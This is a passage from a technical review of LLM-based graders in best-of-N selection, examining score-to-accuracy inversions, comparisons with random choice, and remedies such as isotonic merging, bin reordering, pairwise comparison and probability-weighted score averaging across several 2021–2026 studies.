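The top bin's accuracy (87%) is also not fully independent evidence that its scores are reliable. Nearly every run of the loop ends with a 10, so this accuracy is almost the same quantity as the loop's success rate (85%). The finished programs are usually correct, but neither figure shows how much of this is due to the grader recognising correct programs and how much to the revisions.

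The results for the other loops suggest that revision accounts for much of the improvement. Free-form criticism without a rubric raised Gemma's success rate from 50% to 71%. The task-specific rubric added another 14 points, but it changed both the feedback and the score that stops the loop, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Nor does the comparison between the loop and best-of-5 selection isolate the difference between stopping and ranking. One system stops at a 10 and works on revised programs, while the other ranks independent ones. Two further experiments would help:

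- Generate independent programs one at a time and stop at the first that scores 10. If a reliable top bin is all that stopping needs, this should work wherever the top bin is reliable. On travel tasks it would probably fail, given the 13 wrong selections.
- Revise every program a fixed number of times, then rank the results. If disorder in the middle of the range is what makes ranking fail, the failure should persist when revised programs often score below 10.

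LeVine and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They call their claim about the top bin "narrower than it sounds", because it applies only to programs that the loop has shaped to satisfy the rubric.

### The supply of correct candidates

Selection cannot succeed if every candidate is wrong. Iyengar uses "coverage" for the chance that at least one candidate is correct. With a 3% success rate per attempt, coverage for five independent candidates is 14%. If some travel tasks are harder than others, average coverage is lower. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise treat coverage and the grader's ROC curve as separate factors that together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible result.

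The shortage matters a lot because travel planning makes up 15 of the 48 tasks. The repair loop raised Gemma's success rate on them from 3% to 83%, which accounts for about 25 of the 35 points by which the loop beat a single attempt overall. Even a perfect grader could not have gained that much by choosing among five independent programs. Most of the difference between the loop and best-of-5 selection can therefore be explained without an inversion.

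The pattern across models fits this explanation too. Adding a task rubric to best-of-5 selection did not improve on self-rating for Gemma-4-26B or Qwen3.6-27B, another open model. LeVine and colleagues suggest that smaller open models may not rank programs in the right order, but they drew no score-to-accuracy curve for Qwen. Gemma and Qwen each solve only 3% of travel tasks in a single attempt. The four OpenAI models solve 43% to 47%, so their pools are much more likely to contain both correct and wrong travel programs. For these four models, selection by task rubric beat a single attempt by 8 to 11 points.

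The lack of correct travel programs can't fully explain why rubric selection didn't help more. On the other 33 tasks, where correct programs were common, Gemma's single attempts were right about 71% of the time. Rubric selection's overall result of 50% implies that it was right on roughly 66% to 73% of those tasks, depending on how many travel tasks it solved, so it brought little or no gain there.

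One possible reason is that Gemma tends to solve a given task either almost always or almost never, which leaves few pools with both correct and wrong programs. The standard error of the single-attempt result, one point over ten trials, allows a rough check. If outcomes on different tasks are independent, it implies that p(1 − p) averages about 0.05 across tasks, where p is the chance that Gemma solves a task in one attempt. Because the published error is rounded, the average could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.11. Perfect selection between two candidates would have raised accuracy by this average, which is about five points and possibly as little as one.

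The alternative is that the grader couldn't tell correct programs from wrong ones for the same task. Ranking Gemma's programs with a stronger grader would help decide between the two explanations. LeVine and colleagues tried a grader from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only in the repair loop and only on programs by GPT-4.1.

### Whether selection did worse than random choice

The AUROC of 0.700 on independent candidates seems to contradict the claim that Gemma ranks badly. If that AUROC held within each task, the best-of-2 formula would give a gain over random choice of 0.4 times the average of p(1 − p). The gain would be up to six percentage points using the success rates for the four task families, or about two using the standard error's estimate of 0.05 for that average. Selecting from five candidates would usually gain more than selecting from two.

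But the AUROC pools all the tasks, and much of it may come from the difference between travel planning and the other tasks. Suppose a grader gave every travel program a low score and every other program a high one. It would be useless for selection because all candidates for a task would tie. With Gemma's single-attempt success rates, its pooled AUROC would still be 0.79, higher than the 0.700 that LeVine and colleagues measured. The measured 0.700 is therefore compatible with a within-task AUROC of 0.5 or lower.

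Rubric selection and single attempts both succeeded 50% of the time, so the outcome shows neither a benefit nor a harm. Each rate has a standard error of about one point, so the results are consistent with a true difference of up to about three points in either direction. Rubric selection scored three points below selection by the model's own ratings. That gap is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence that the rubric scores were less useful for selection than the model's own ratings, but it is not a comparison with random choice.

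The claim that selection can do worse than random choice therefore remains an inference from the curve. In the experiment, rubric selection brought Gemma no measurable benefit over a single attempt, though it took about 87 seconds and 55,000 tokens per task, more than twice the time and about twice the tokens of the repair loop. Single attempts only approximate random choice in this study, but a direct comparison would need no new experiment. LeVine and colleagues had to label all 2,160 programs as correct or incorrect to measure the ECE, and the fraction labeled correct is the expected accuracy of random choice from the same pools.

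## Experiments that compare selection by score with random choice

Selecting by Gemma's rubric scores caused no measured loss, even though the scores had a measured inversion. In the same study, selecting programs by a rule-based checker's scores gave clearly worse results than a single attempt. Nobody has published a score-to-accuracy curve for that checker. A complete test would report both the curve and the accuracy of choosing at random from the same candidates, but few experiments report even the random-choice accuracy.

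### Selection that did worse than a single attempt

LeVine and colleagues built the checker to see whether ordinary code could replace the language model as the grader. It parses a candidate program without running it and subtracts points for faulty syntax, a badly formatted answer, and tool calls that don't match the documentation, such as a call with a missing argument. It does not check whether the program uses the right tools, passes the right values or takes the steps in the right order.

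The table shows results on M3ToolEval for four OpenAI models. The last three columns are for best-of-5 selection, and the standard errors are one or two percentage points.

| Model | Single attempt | Static checker | Model's own rating | Task rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64% | 54% | 65% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 56% | 65% | 75% |
| o3-mini | 66% | 57% | 61% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 55% | 62% | 76% |

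Selection by the static checker was right 55.5% of the time on average, ten points below a single attempt. Run-to-run variation can't explain a gap of this size on all four models. Rubric selection was right about 76% of the time with the same candidates, so on at least a fifth of the tasks the checker's scores led to a wrong program when a correct one was available.

The comparison still has a weakness, because the single attempts and the best-of-5 candidates used different temperature and top-p settings, which control how random a model's output is. Single attempts used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 1.0, while each best-of-5 candidate used a temperature within 0.25 of 0.7 and a top-p between 0.9 and 1.0. If the checker only matched random choice, these differences must have lowered the programs' average accuracy by about ten points. That seems unlikely, since the temperatures centre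 on the same value and a lower top-p only removes the least likely words. The average accuracy of the programs in the pools would show whether it happened.

If the single attempt is a fair substitute for random choice, the checker's scores must have an inversion on at least some of the tasks, because selecting by score from independent candidates couldn't otherwise do worse than choosing at random. The result doesn't show where in the score range the inversion lies.

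One possible cause, which nobody has tested, is that the penalty system lets incomplete programs outscore correct ones. A program that skips a necessary tool call loses no points for the omission. A correct program that makes the call loses points if it passes an argument by position where the documentation names it, even though the program may still run correctly.

The same checker was useful for feedback. When LeVine and colleagues gave the model the checker's error messages and let it revise its program, success rates rose to between 70% and 73%.

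The checker is not a language model, so its failure does not show an LLM grader doing worse than random choice. The self-rating results come closer to showing this. When each model rated its own five programs without a rubric, three of the four OpenAI models selected a correct program less often than they produced one in a single attempt. The differences, in the order of the table, were +1, −2, −5 and −3 percentage points. Only the five-point loss for o3-mini is clearly larger than its standard error, and the varied sampling settings could explain some of it.

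With the other three models, self-rated selection beat a single attempt, by three points with Gemma-4-26B, five with Qwen3.6-27B and one with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Averaged over all seven models, both methods were right 62% of the time. On API-Bank, a benchmark in which most tasks need only one tool call, self-rated selection was right 73% of the time with each OpenAI model, against 72% for a single attempt. Overall, the evidence suggests that these ratings carried little information about correctness, not that they usually ranked worse answers higher. With GPT-4.1, self-rated selection used about seven times as many tokens as a single attempt and took six times as long.

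LeVine and colleagues published no score-to-accuracy curve for the self-ratings, so nobody can say whether the small losses came from an inversion.

### A judge that got one question fewer than the first sample

In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) report a case in which an LLM judge did worse than taking the first candidate. A model with 3 billion parameters wrote four answers to each question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document. DeepSeek-R1-7B, another open model, then chose the answer it judged best. It saw the documents but not the reference answer. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the reference after standard clean-up of punctuation and similar details.

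On 30 questions, the results were:

| Method | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's choice | 3 | 10.0% |
| First sample | 4 | 13.3% |
| Majority vote | 6 | 20.0% |
| Judge with limited authority | 8 | 26.7% |

The first sample is a better baseline here than in the M3ToolEval experiments. All four answers came from the same model with the same settings, so the first has the same expected accuracy as a random choice from the four. Averaging the accuracy of all four would estimate that figure with less noise, because the first sample is only one draw per question.

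The results are too weak to support Zhang and colleagues' description of the judge as "actively harmful". The judge got one fewer question right than the first sample, and the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from about 3% to 26%, which includes the accuracy of both the first sample and the majority vote. Even the three-question gap between the judge and the majority vote is weak evidence. The usual exact test uses only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong. If there were only three such questions and the majority vote got them all right, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance 25% of the time. That probability would be higher if there were more such questions and the gap stayed the same.

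Two larger tests found no harm from using the judge's choices. On 500 GSM8K problems, the judge's choice was correct 284 times and the first candidate was correct 277 times. On 300 HotpotQA questions, the judge's choice was correct 47 times and the first candidate 46 times. The first candidate was not a random draw, because each of the four candidates came from a differently trained version of the small model and the first always came from the same version.

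Selection also could not change the answer on 352 of the 500 GSM8K problems and 172 of the 300 HotpotQA questions, because all four candidates in the pool gave the same one. The judge's net gain of seven correct answers on GSM8K therefore came from the other 148 problems, where it amounts to almost five percentage points. An average over all problems can make a grader's benefit or harm look smaller than it is on the problems where candidates disagree.

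Zhang and colleagues propose to limit what the judge can overrule, not to improve its scores. Their rule for HotpotQA works as follows:

1. The majority answer is the default.
2. The judge's choice replaces it only if that choice appears word for word in the documents and the majority answer does not.
3. If neither appears, the system can use a newly derived answer, called a repair, provided that the repair does appear in the documents.

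They developed the rule on 120 other questions and fixed it before testing it on the 30. It kept the majority answer on 22 questions, used the judge's choice on four and a repair on four. It never replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one, and it added two correct answers. It got 52 of the 300 HotpotQA questions right, compared with 46 for the majority vote.

The rule plausibly prevents some bad choices, because a wrong answer can displace a correct majority answer only if the documents contain the wrong answer and not the correct one. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of restricting the judge. A repair is a new answer, so the rule can succeed even when all four candidates are wrong, which selection alone cannot do. On GSM8K the rule doesn't use the judge's preference and returns a newly derived and checked answer if there is one, or the majority answer otherwise. Its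 58.2% accuracy there, compared with 56.8% for the judge, shows the value of deriving the answer again. Testing the rule without repairs would show how much restricting the judge contributes.

### Video graders and a true random-choice baseline

*When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (Weng and Huang, 2026) compares selection by score with random choice from the same pool of answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes video as input, wrote five answers to a question about each of 400 videos. Four other models then scored the answers, and each selected the answer it scored highest for each question.

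Some candidates' correctness was unknown, so Weng and Huang give most results as ranges. The last two columns below use the midpoints of those ranges. Recovery is again the share of the possible gain over random choice.

| Selector | Accuracy | Gain over random choice | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43.2–43.5% | – | 0% |
| Molmo2-8B | 46.5% | 3 points | 11% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 47.8–48.5% | 5 points | 17% |
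| GLM-4.5V | 50.5–50.8% | 7 points | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 53.3–53.5% | 10 points | 35% |
| Perfect selection | 72.3–72.5% | 29 points | 100% |

All four graders did better than random choice. The first sample's accuracy was 44.0%, less than one point from random choice, so a single attempt would have been a good substitute for random choice here. One 95% interval for the difference between Qwen and InternVL is 1.3 to 8.7 points. If the gains over random choice are similarly uncertain, Qwen's ten-point gain is well beyond chance, but Molmo's three-point gain may not be.

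The recovery figures are similar to the 21% that Landesberg found for GPT-5 on Chatbot Arena prompts. In both studies, selection by score helped, but much less than always picking the best candidate would have. The video study's main results do not include a score-to-accuracy curve, so they can't show whether an inversion caused part of the shortfall.

Weng and Huang were mainly interested in how to choose a grader, and their results show how a test can lead to choosing the wrong one. They asked each model to tell a true statement about a video from a false one. In one version of the test, the false statement said that an event in the video had not happened. In the other, it described an event that had happened but changed a detail, such as whether an object was partly hidden or fully visible.

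InternVL was right 86.5% of the time when the false statement denied the event. But it was right 74.6% of the time without the video, so most of its success came from the wording of the statements. When the false statement changed a detail, InternVL was right only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while Qwen was right 64% of the time.

The second version of the test was closer to the real task. Of the 100 wrong answers that Weng and Huang labelled by hand, 73 had a wrong detail and only three denied the event. A developer who chose InternVL because it did well on denials would get about half the gain that Qwen provides, but InternVL was still more accurate than random choice.

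### Tests with a known chance level

In some experiments, the researchers decide how many candidates are acceptable, so the accuracy of random choice can be calculated. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested judges on the work of AI research agents, which search for information and write reports. A language model inserted one specific fault into a record of an agent's steps or into its final report, and two human annotators confirmed that the fault appeared only in the edited version. The judge scored both versions and was counted as correct only if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

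The best of 14 judges were right on 45.7% of pairs with a reasoning fault, 54.5% of those with a tool-use fault and 47.5% of those with a fault in the final report. The test counts ties as failures, whereas a real system would break them at random and be right half the time. The two figures below 50% therefore don't establish that selection by score would do worse than random choice. With ties broken at random, a judge with a 45.7% success rate could be right on 46% to 73% of pairs, depending on how many of its failures were ties.

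The results for the weakest judges depend heavily on how ties are treated. Qwen3-32B gave the original the higher score in none of the 140 reasoning pairs. It very likely gave both versions the same score in nearly all of them, because if it had scored the faulty version higher every time, reversing its scores would produce a perfect grader. With ties broken at random, selection by such scores would be about as accurate as random choice.

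Wang and colleagues also tested selection from larger sets, in which a judge had to score the original above four to seven faulty versions. Accuracy was lower than on single pairs. It fell most for records of the agent's steps, which are long and scatter the relevant evidence, and less for final reports.

Some decline is inevitable because the chance level also falls. Random choice finds the one original 50% of the time in a pair, 20% in a set of five and 12.5% in a set of eight, and a grader that gave random scores without ties would do the same. The decline therefore shows that success on pairs is a poor estimate of success on larger sets, but it does not show that selection by score is worse than random choice.

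These sets also differ from an ordinary best-of-N pool because the faulty versions are copies of the original with one small change, and a judge has to notice that change to rank them correctly. Separate attempts at a task usually differ in many ways, which may make them easier to rank, but they can also contain kinds of errors that the researchers didn't think to insert.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, asks models which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers, so random choice is right half the time. A language model wrote the proposals, and researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals that one researcher rated at least two points apart while strongly confident about both. From other researchers' ratings, Baig and colleagues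 estimate that an expert would agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which agreed with the researchers on between 41% and 60% of the pairs, with Claude Fable 5 agreeing most often. Most of these figures come from showing the models both proposals together, but some models also scored one proposal at a time, which is closer to how a grader works in best-of-N selection. When scoring proposals separately, Fable 5 chose the preferred one 58% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 46% at low effort.

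The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so guessing would give a result between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Fable 5's best result is at the upper edge of that range, and the other models are inside it. Even one result above the range would not be surprising, because if all 19 models guessed independently, the chance of at least one such result would be about 38%.

The true uncertainty is larger because the 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, and one proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. If a model badly misjudged a proposal that appears in ten pairs, its result could change by as much as 11 percentage points.

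The overlap matters for low scores too. The lowest result, about 41%, is compatible with guessing, and even a score below 40% could reflect a few proposals that appear many times. Showing that a model's preferences are opposed to those of researchers would require the same result on new proposals.

TASTE also differs from best-of-N selection because most of its pairs contain proposals written for different questions. Models did worse on pairs of proposals for the same question, which resemble selection within a task. Their explanations for these pairs often relied on how directly a proposal answered the question, although they had been instructed not to consider this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on 18 such pairs rose by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. That is too few for a firm conclusion, but it suggests that a grader could rank proposals wrongly by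 giving a high score to weaker research that follows the wording of the question.

### Declines in very large pools

The older evidence that selection by score can reduce accuracy comes from much larger pools. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a solution to a GSM8K problem was correct, then kept the highest-scored solution. Accuracy rose as the pool grew to about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They suggested that larger pools were more likely to contain wrong solutions that the grader scored highly. Even after the decline began, accuracy stayed well above that of a single attempt, so selection by score still did better than random choice.

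Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the same effect using a large reward model as the standard of quality. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and used them to select responses from increasingly large pools. As the pools grew, the smaller models' scores for the selected responses kept rising. The large model's scores for those responses rose more slowly, and eventually fell when the smallest models were used for selection.

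In *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied systems that generate programs one after another until one passes a set of tests. Some wrong programs pass, and generating more programs does not make a passing program more likely to be correct. This limits accuracy but does not necessarily make results decline. Results do decline with more attempts when a wrong program counts as worse than no answer, and they found that the best number of attempts could then be below ten. The tests give only a pass or a fail, so disordered scores in the middle range can't be the cause of this decline.

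In a later example, Yano and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell with some reward models, in pools of up to 10,000 answers.

All these effects come from the top of the score range, which determines almost every selection from a large pool. The decline therefore does not support LeVine and colleagues' claim, made about pools of five, that disorder in the middle of the range makes selection fail.

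However, the top score can differ from task to task. If the candidates for a hard task never score above 0.8, 0.8 is the top score for that task, even if it is in the middle of the curve pooled across all tasks. As the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of selection on that task approaches that of candidates scored 0.8. If those candidates are always wrong, as they were in Gemma's pooled curve, generating more candidates makes a correct selection less likely.

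## Tests of remedies: recalibrating, reordering and changing how the grader is asked

A developer who finds an inversion can remap the grader's scores or change how the grader produces them. Many remappings cannot improve selection because they leave the scores in the same order.

### Rescaling that keeps the order

Landesberg proves that a strictly increasing conversion never changes which candidate has the highest score, because it preserves the order of the candidates, including ties. The S-shaped curve that van der Laan and van der Laan fitted to ArmoRM's scores is one such conversion. To fix the "bad-middle" grader from the theory section, a conversion would have to give a score of 0.8 a lower value than a score of 0.6, which no increasing function can do.

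Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, show that converting a grader's scores can reduce error without improving the ranking. They had four language models score responses from five datasets on a scale from 1 to 5 and compared the scores with human ratings. They fitted 17 conversion methods on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. Fourteen methods improved significantly on the raw scores, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after conversion.

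Their preferred method, quantile matching, replaces a model's score with the human rating at the same percentile. If 30% of the model's scores are 3 or lower and 30% of human ratings are 2 or lower, a 3 becomes a 2. The method ignores which score goes with which rating, so a model that ranked responses in exactly the opposite order to people could match the human distribution perfectly and still have the ranking backwards. The study measured agreement with ratings, not correctness, so it doesn't show whether any model's score-to-accuracy curve had an inversion before or after conversion.

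Converting scores separately for each task does not help selection either, if each conversion is increasing. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), a language model ranked documents for search queries by comparing them in groups of ten. The model also answered five yes-or-no questions about each document, and the researchers used these answers to shift and stretch each query's scores onto a common scale. This raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795, but it did not change the order of documents within each query.

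A conversion like this can remove an inversion from a pooled curve without improving selection. In the earlier example of a false inversion, replacing each score with its accuracy for that type of task would make the pooled curve rise perfectly, but the system would still pick the same candidates. A test of a remedy therefore needs to use within-task curves or measure selection directly.

Rescaling can change which answers a system accepts when it compares scores with a fixed threshold. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that either accepts an answer or sends it for review. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as sending one for review, the system should accept only answers with at least a 90% chance of being correct. In one test on mathematics problems, recalibration lowered the highest score for a Qwen model's answers from 0.900015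 to 0.899516, just below that threshold, and the share of answers accepted fell from 73% to zero.

### Merging and reordering bins

Two other conversions do change selection. Isotonic regression gives bins that are in the wrong order the same score. Reordering ranks the bins by their measured accuracy, so a candidate that scored 0.6 can beat one that scored 0.8.

For the bad-middle grader, isotonic regression merges the bins at 0.6 and 0.8. The merged bin holds 70% of candidates, and 34.3% of them are correct. The selected candidate comes from this bin in 77% of pairs, so best-of-2 accuracy is 0.04 × 0.30 + 0.77 × 0.343 + 0.19 × 0.87, or 44.1%. Reordering moves the 0.8 bin to the bottom of the ranking, below 0.4, and raises accuracy to 54.9%.

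The table shows the results of applying both repairs to the two graders from the theory section. Choosing a candidate at random gives a correct answer 38.7% of the time for the bad-middle grader and 44.0% of the time for the bad-top grader.

| Grader | Scores used | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | Limit at large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-middle | Original | 36.9% | 40.3% | 57.0% | 87% |
| Bad-middle | Merged | 44.1% | 55.9% | 68.6% | 87% |
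| Bad-middle | Reordered | 54.9% | 70.0% | 77.6% | 87% |
| Bad-top | Original | 50.8% | 51.3% | 43.8% | 30% |
| Bad-top | Merged | 52.0% | 58.4% | 59.9% | 60% |
| Bad-top | Reordered | 54.0% | 64.9% | 69.2% | 70% |

Merging two bins that are truly in the wrong order always improves selection from independent candidates for one task. Before the merge, the less accurate bin has the higher score, so the system picks from it too often for its size. After the merge, the system picks from each bin in proportion to its size.

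Reordering the score bins by their true accuracies is the best possible use of the binned scores, because it always keeps the candidate most likely to be correct given its score. Medlock and Oppenheim applied the same idea to thresholds rather than ranking.

With two candidates, merging two neighbouring bins gives exactly half the benefit of swapping them. For the bad-middle grader, swapping only 0.6 and 0.8 would raise the result from 36.9% to 51.3%, while merging them raises it to 44.1%. After the swap, moving 0.8 below 0.4 as well adds the remaining 3.6 points.

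#### What merging loses

Dey and colleagues calculate how much worse a score is as a probability estimate when its order has to be preserved. This loss, which they call the pooling gap, is the average squared difference between the true accuracy at each original score and the value that isotonic regression assigns. In their example, three equally common scores have accuracies of 0, 1 and ½, from lowest to highest. Isotonic regression assigns them 0, ¾ and ¾, so the pooling gap is 1/24. If candidates for one task had these scores and accuracies, best-of-N accuracy in large pools would approach 50% with the original scores, 75% after merging the top two scores and 100% after reordering the scores by accuracy.

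For the bad-middle grader, isotonic regression reduces the mean squared difference between the scores and the true accuracies from 0.196 to 0.062, which is the pooling gap. This removes about 68% of the error but gives only 40% of the best-of-2 improvement that reordering gives. A reduction in squared error can therefore overstate how much selection has improved.

The repaired scores also look perfectly calibrated. Every candidate in the merged bin gets a score of 0.343, and 34.3% of them are correct, even though the bin mixes candidates that are right 60% of the time with candidates that are never right.

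#### Tests on real graders

Landesberg tested isotonic regression on the scores of five judges. It raised the pooled correlation with the reference labels by an average of 23%, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. He presents this as confirmation of his proof, but strictly, the proof doesn't cover isotonic regression, which can turn different scores into ties. The small change suggests that these judges had no large inversions that merging scores could repair, but Landesberg did not publish their curves from before or after the regression.

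He also tried a conversion that accounts for response length. Recovery rose 2.6 points, but agreement with the labels on untied pairs fell 3.7 points. He argues that length improved recovery only by breaking ties, in a way that had little to do with quality. If the gain is real, though, length must carry some information about quality, because a tie-break unrelated to quality would do no better on average than the random one it replaced. Agreement could still fall because the newly untied pairs are harder to judge than those already decided.

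The evidence on reordering is less direct. Dey and colleagues compared several conversions of confidence scores in six settings where the test questions differed from the original ones. One conversion could reverse the order of scores, but it had a higher average squared error than their order-preserving method in all six. Their method also used unlabelled examples of the new questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preserving the order. Their main experiments did not measure best-of-N selection. The large gains from reordering in the table were calculated for invented graders, not measured in experiments.

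### When a repair makes selection worse

Both repairs depend on the measured curve, so they can lower accuracy when that curve is wrong. Suppose candidates scored 0.8 by the bad-middle grader were right 70% of the time, so there was no inversion. Best-of-2 selection would then be right 68.4% of the time. With 20 labelled candidates in each bin, the bins at 0.6 and 0.8 would appear in the wrong order about one time in five. Swapping them would lower accuracy to 66.0%, and merging them would lower it to 67.2%. These losses are much smaller than the gains from repairing the real inversion, but a developer who repairs every dip will cause them often.

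Pooling is a more serious risk because collecting more labels does not remove it. In the false-inversion example, reordering by pooled accuracy ranks the score 0.8 last. This reverses the correct order on hard tasks and lowers best-of-2 accuracy from 49.0% to 47.9%.

Isotonic regression does even more damage here. It first merges the bins at 0.6 and 0.8, whose combined accuracy is 41%. That is lower than the 50% accuracy at 0.4, so it merges all three bins. Every candidate then has the same score, so selection becomes random choice, with an accuracy of 43.8%. In the hidden-inversion example, the pooled curve rises, so neither repair changes anything and selection remains slightly worse than random choice.

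The score-to-accuracy curve can also change when the candidates change, as it did for Gemma's rubric grader. LeVine and colleagues published the accuracies at scores of 0.6 and 0.8 only for programs from the repair loop. Anyone using those figures to reorder independent candidates would be assuming that the same inversion occurs among them.

Iyengar found such a shift with 19 reward models that scored answers to MATH-500 problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter model. When he set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would produce. The larger model's answers had higher scores overall, so a table of accuracies by score made for one generator would not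 hold for the other.

Updating a conversion for new questions has mixed results. Dey and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether answers were correct, then used its predictions in place of labels to refit the conversion on harder mathematics problems. Compared with isotonic regression fitted to the original labels, this lowered squared error by 0.0055 for a Llama model's answers but raised it by 0.0008 for a Qwen model's.

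Dey and colleagues also describe a test for deciding whether to adopt a repair. It works like a series of bets, with a starting stake of 1 that is multiplied after each new task by more than 1 if the repair helped and by less than 1 if it hurt. The repair passes if the stake reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of happening if the repair brings no improvement on average. Dey and colleagues measure improvement in squared error, but the test also works for selection accuracy. With their settings, a repair that fixed the choice on 20 tasks and spoiled it on 5 would raise the stake to about 27 and pass, while one that fixed 18 and spoiled 7 would raise it to only about 5 and fail. The developer has to choose the repair and the number of test tasks in advance.

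### Comparing candidates directly

A developer can also show the grader two candidates together and ask which is better. Landesberg tested this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of responses that the model had also scored separately. The share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 500 of the pairs, one response was deliberately bad, which raised both recovery figures.

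Resolving ties accounts for at least 70% of the overall increase in agreement with the reference labels. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 had given both responses the same score although their labels differed. When asked to compare them, it chose one in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a random tie-break. As discussed earlier, the labels may have come from GPT-5 itself, so the result could partly measure the model's consistency with its own scores.

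The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four candidates per prompt. The table shows recovery when the judge scored each candidate separately, compared all six possible pairs, or compared only four of those pairs.

| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | Six comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

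Separate scoring was better with both judges and used less than half as many tokens as six comparisons. The samples are small, and four comparisons did better than six, which suggests that some differences of several points are due to chance. GPT-5 also recovered far more with separate scores here (79.8%) than in the main study (21.0%), and Landesberg does not explain the difference. In another analysis of four-candidate pools, comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%. However, almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons, and Landesberg treats the result as exploratory.

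Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that whether it is better to compare two responses to a prompt or score them separately depends on the judge. On RewardBench, GPT-4o agreed with human preferences on 90.5% of pairs when it compared the responses and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Prometheus-2-7B, a smaller model trained as a judge, was tested on 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench where human judges were unanimous. It agreed with them on 81.6% of pairs when scoring separately but only 33.4% when comparing, answering without reasoning first in both formats.

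The judge's accuracy of 33.4% is far below the 50% expected from random choice, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance. This is clear evidence that selection by an LLM judge can be worse than random, although this judge compared responses instead of scoring them. When the same model explained its reasoning before comparing, its accuracy was 75.4%.

Comparisons do not guarantee a rising curve either. For each of 490 pairs, Landesberg had a judge estimate the probability that response A was better than response B. He calculated a second estimate from the probabilities the model assigned to the answers "A" and "B".

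| Estimated probability that A is better | A was better, stated estimate | A was better, calculated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 12% | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 41% | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 53% | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 46% | 36% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 76% | 61% |

Both curves fall in the middle. When the judge stated a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, A was better only 46% of the time, so following the judge was slightly worse than chance. The drop from 53% to 46% may be noise, because it would be only about one standard error even if the pairs were spread evenly over the bins. Most calculated estimates were close to 0 or 1, so the middle bins of that curve probably contain few pairs as well. The results include no matching curve for answers scored separately, so they do not show whether comparing answers removed an inversion or introduced one.

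### Averaging over possible scores

A language model assigns a probability to every score it could give, and a grading system normally uses only the most likely score. Wang and colleagues tested using the probability-weighted average of all possible scores instead. In their illustration, two responses both have a most likely score of 5, but their averages are 3.84 and 3.31, so averaging breaks the tie.

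The average was more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges and several ways of asking. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses separately and without reasoning, averaging raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Breaking ties explains nearly all of this improvement. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and the average was higher for the better response in 72% of those. Since a tie counts as half correct, breaking these ties should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points, close to the actual gain of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points, against an actual gain of 7.1. Where the most likely scores did not tie, both methods were about equally accurate, so averaging did little to correct pairs that the judge had ranked in the wrong order.

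Breaking ties can also make selection worse. When Mistral-7B reasoned about pairs of responses and then compared them, its most likely answers were 51.0% accurate, close to random choice, on both ordinary chat questions and a harder set. Averaging revealed a preference that was usually right on the ordinary questions, raising accuracy to 79.5%, but usually wrong on the harder ones, lowering it to 39.3%.

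Asking for more detailed scores was less effective than averaging. When Wang and colleagues widened the scale from 9 points to 99, the accuracy of GPT-4o's most likely score fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Reasoning before scoring usually made the average less useful, because the judge then put most of its probability on one score. Judges that gave scores were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons that used averaging. The four judges date from 2024 or earlier, so this may not hold for current models.

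LeVine and colleagues tested averaging in best-of-5 selection on M3ToolEval, using the method from Kwok and colleagues' *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. The grader gives a letter from A to T, and the system averages the 20 possible grades, weighting each by its probability.

| Model | Single attempt | Own rating | Own rating, averaged | Task rubric | Task rubric, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 78% |
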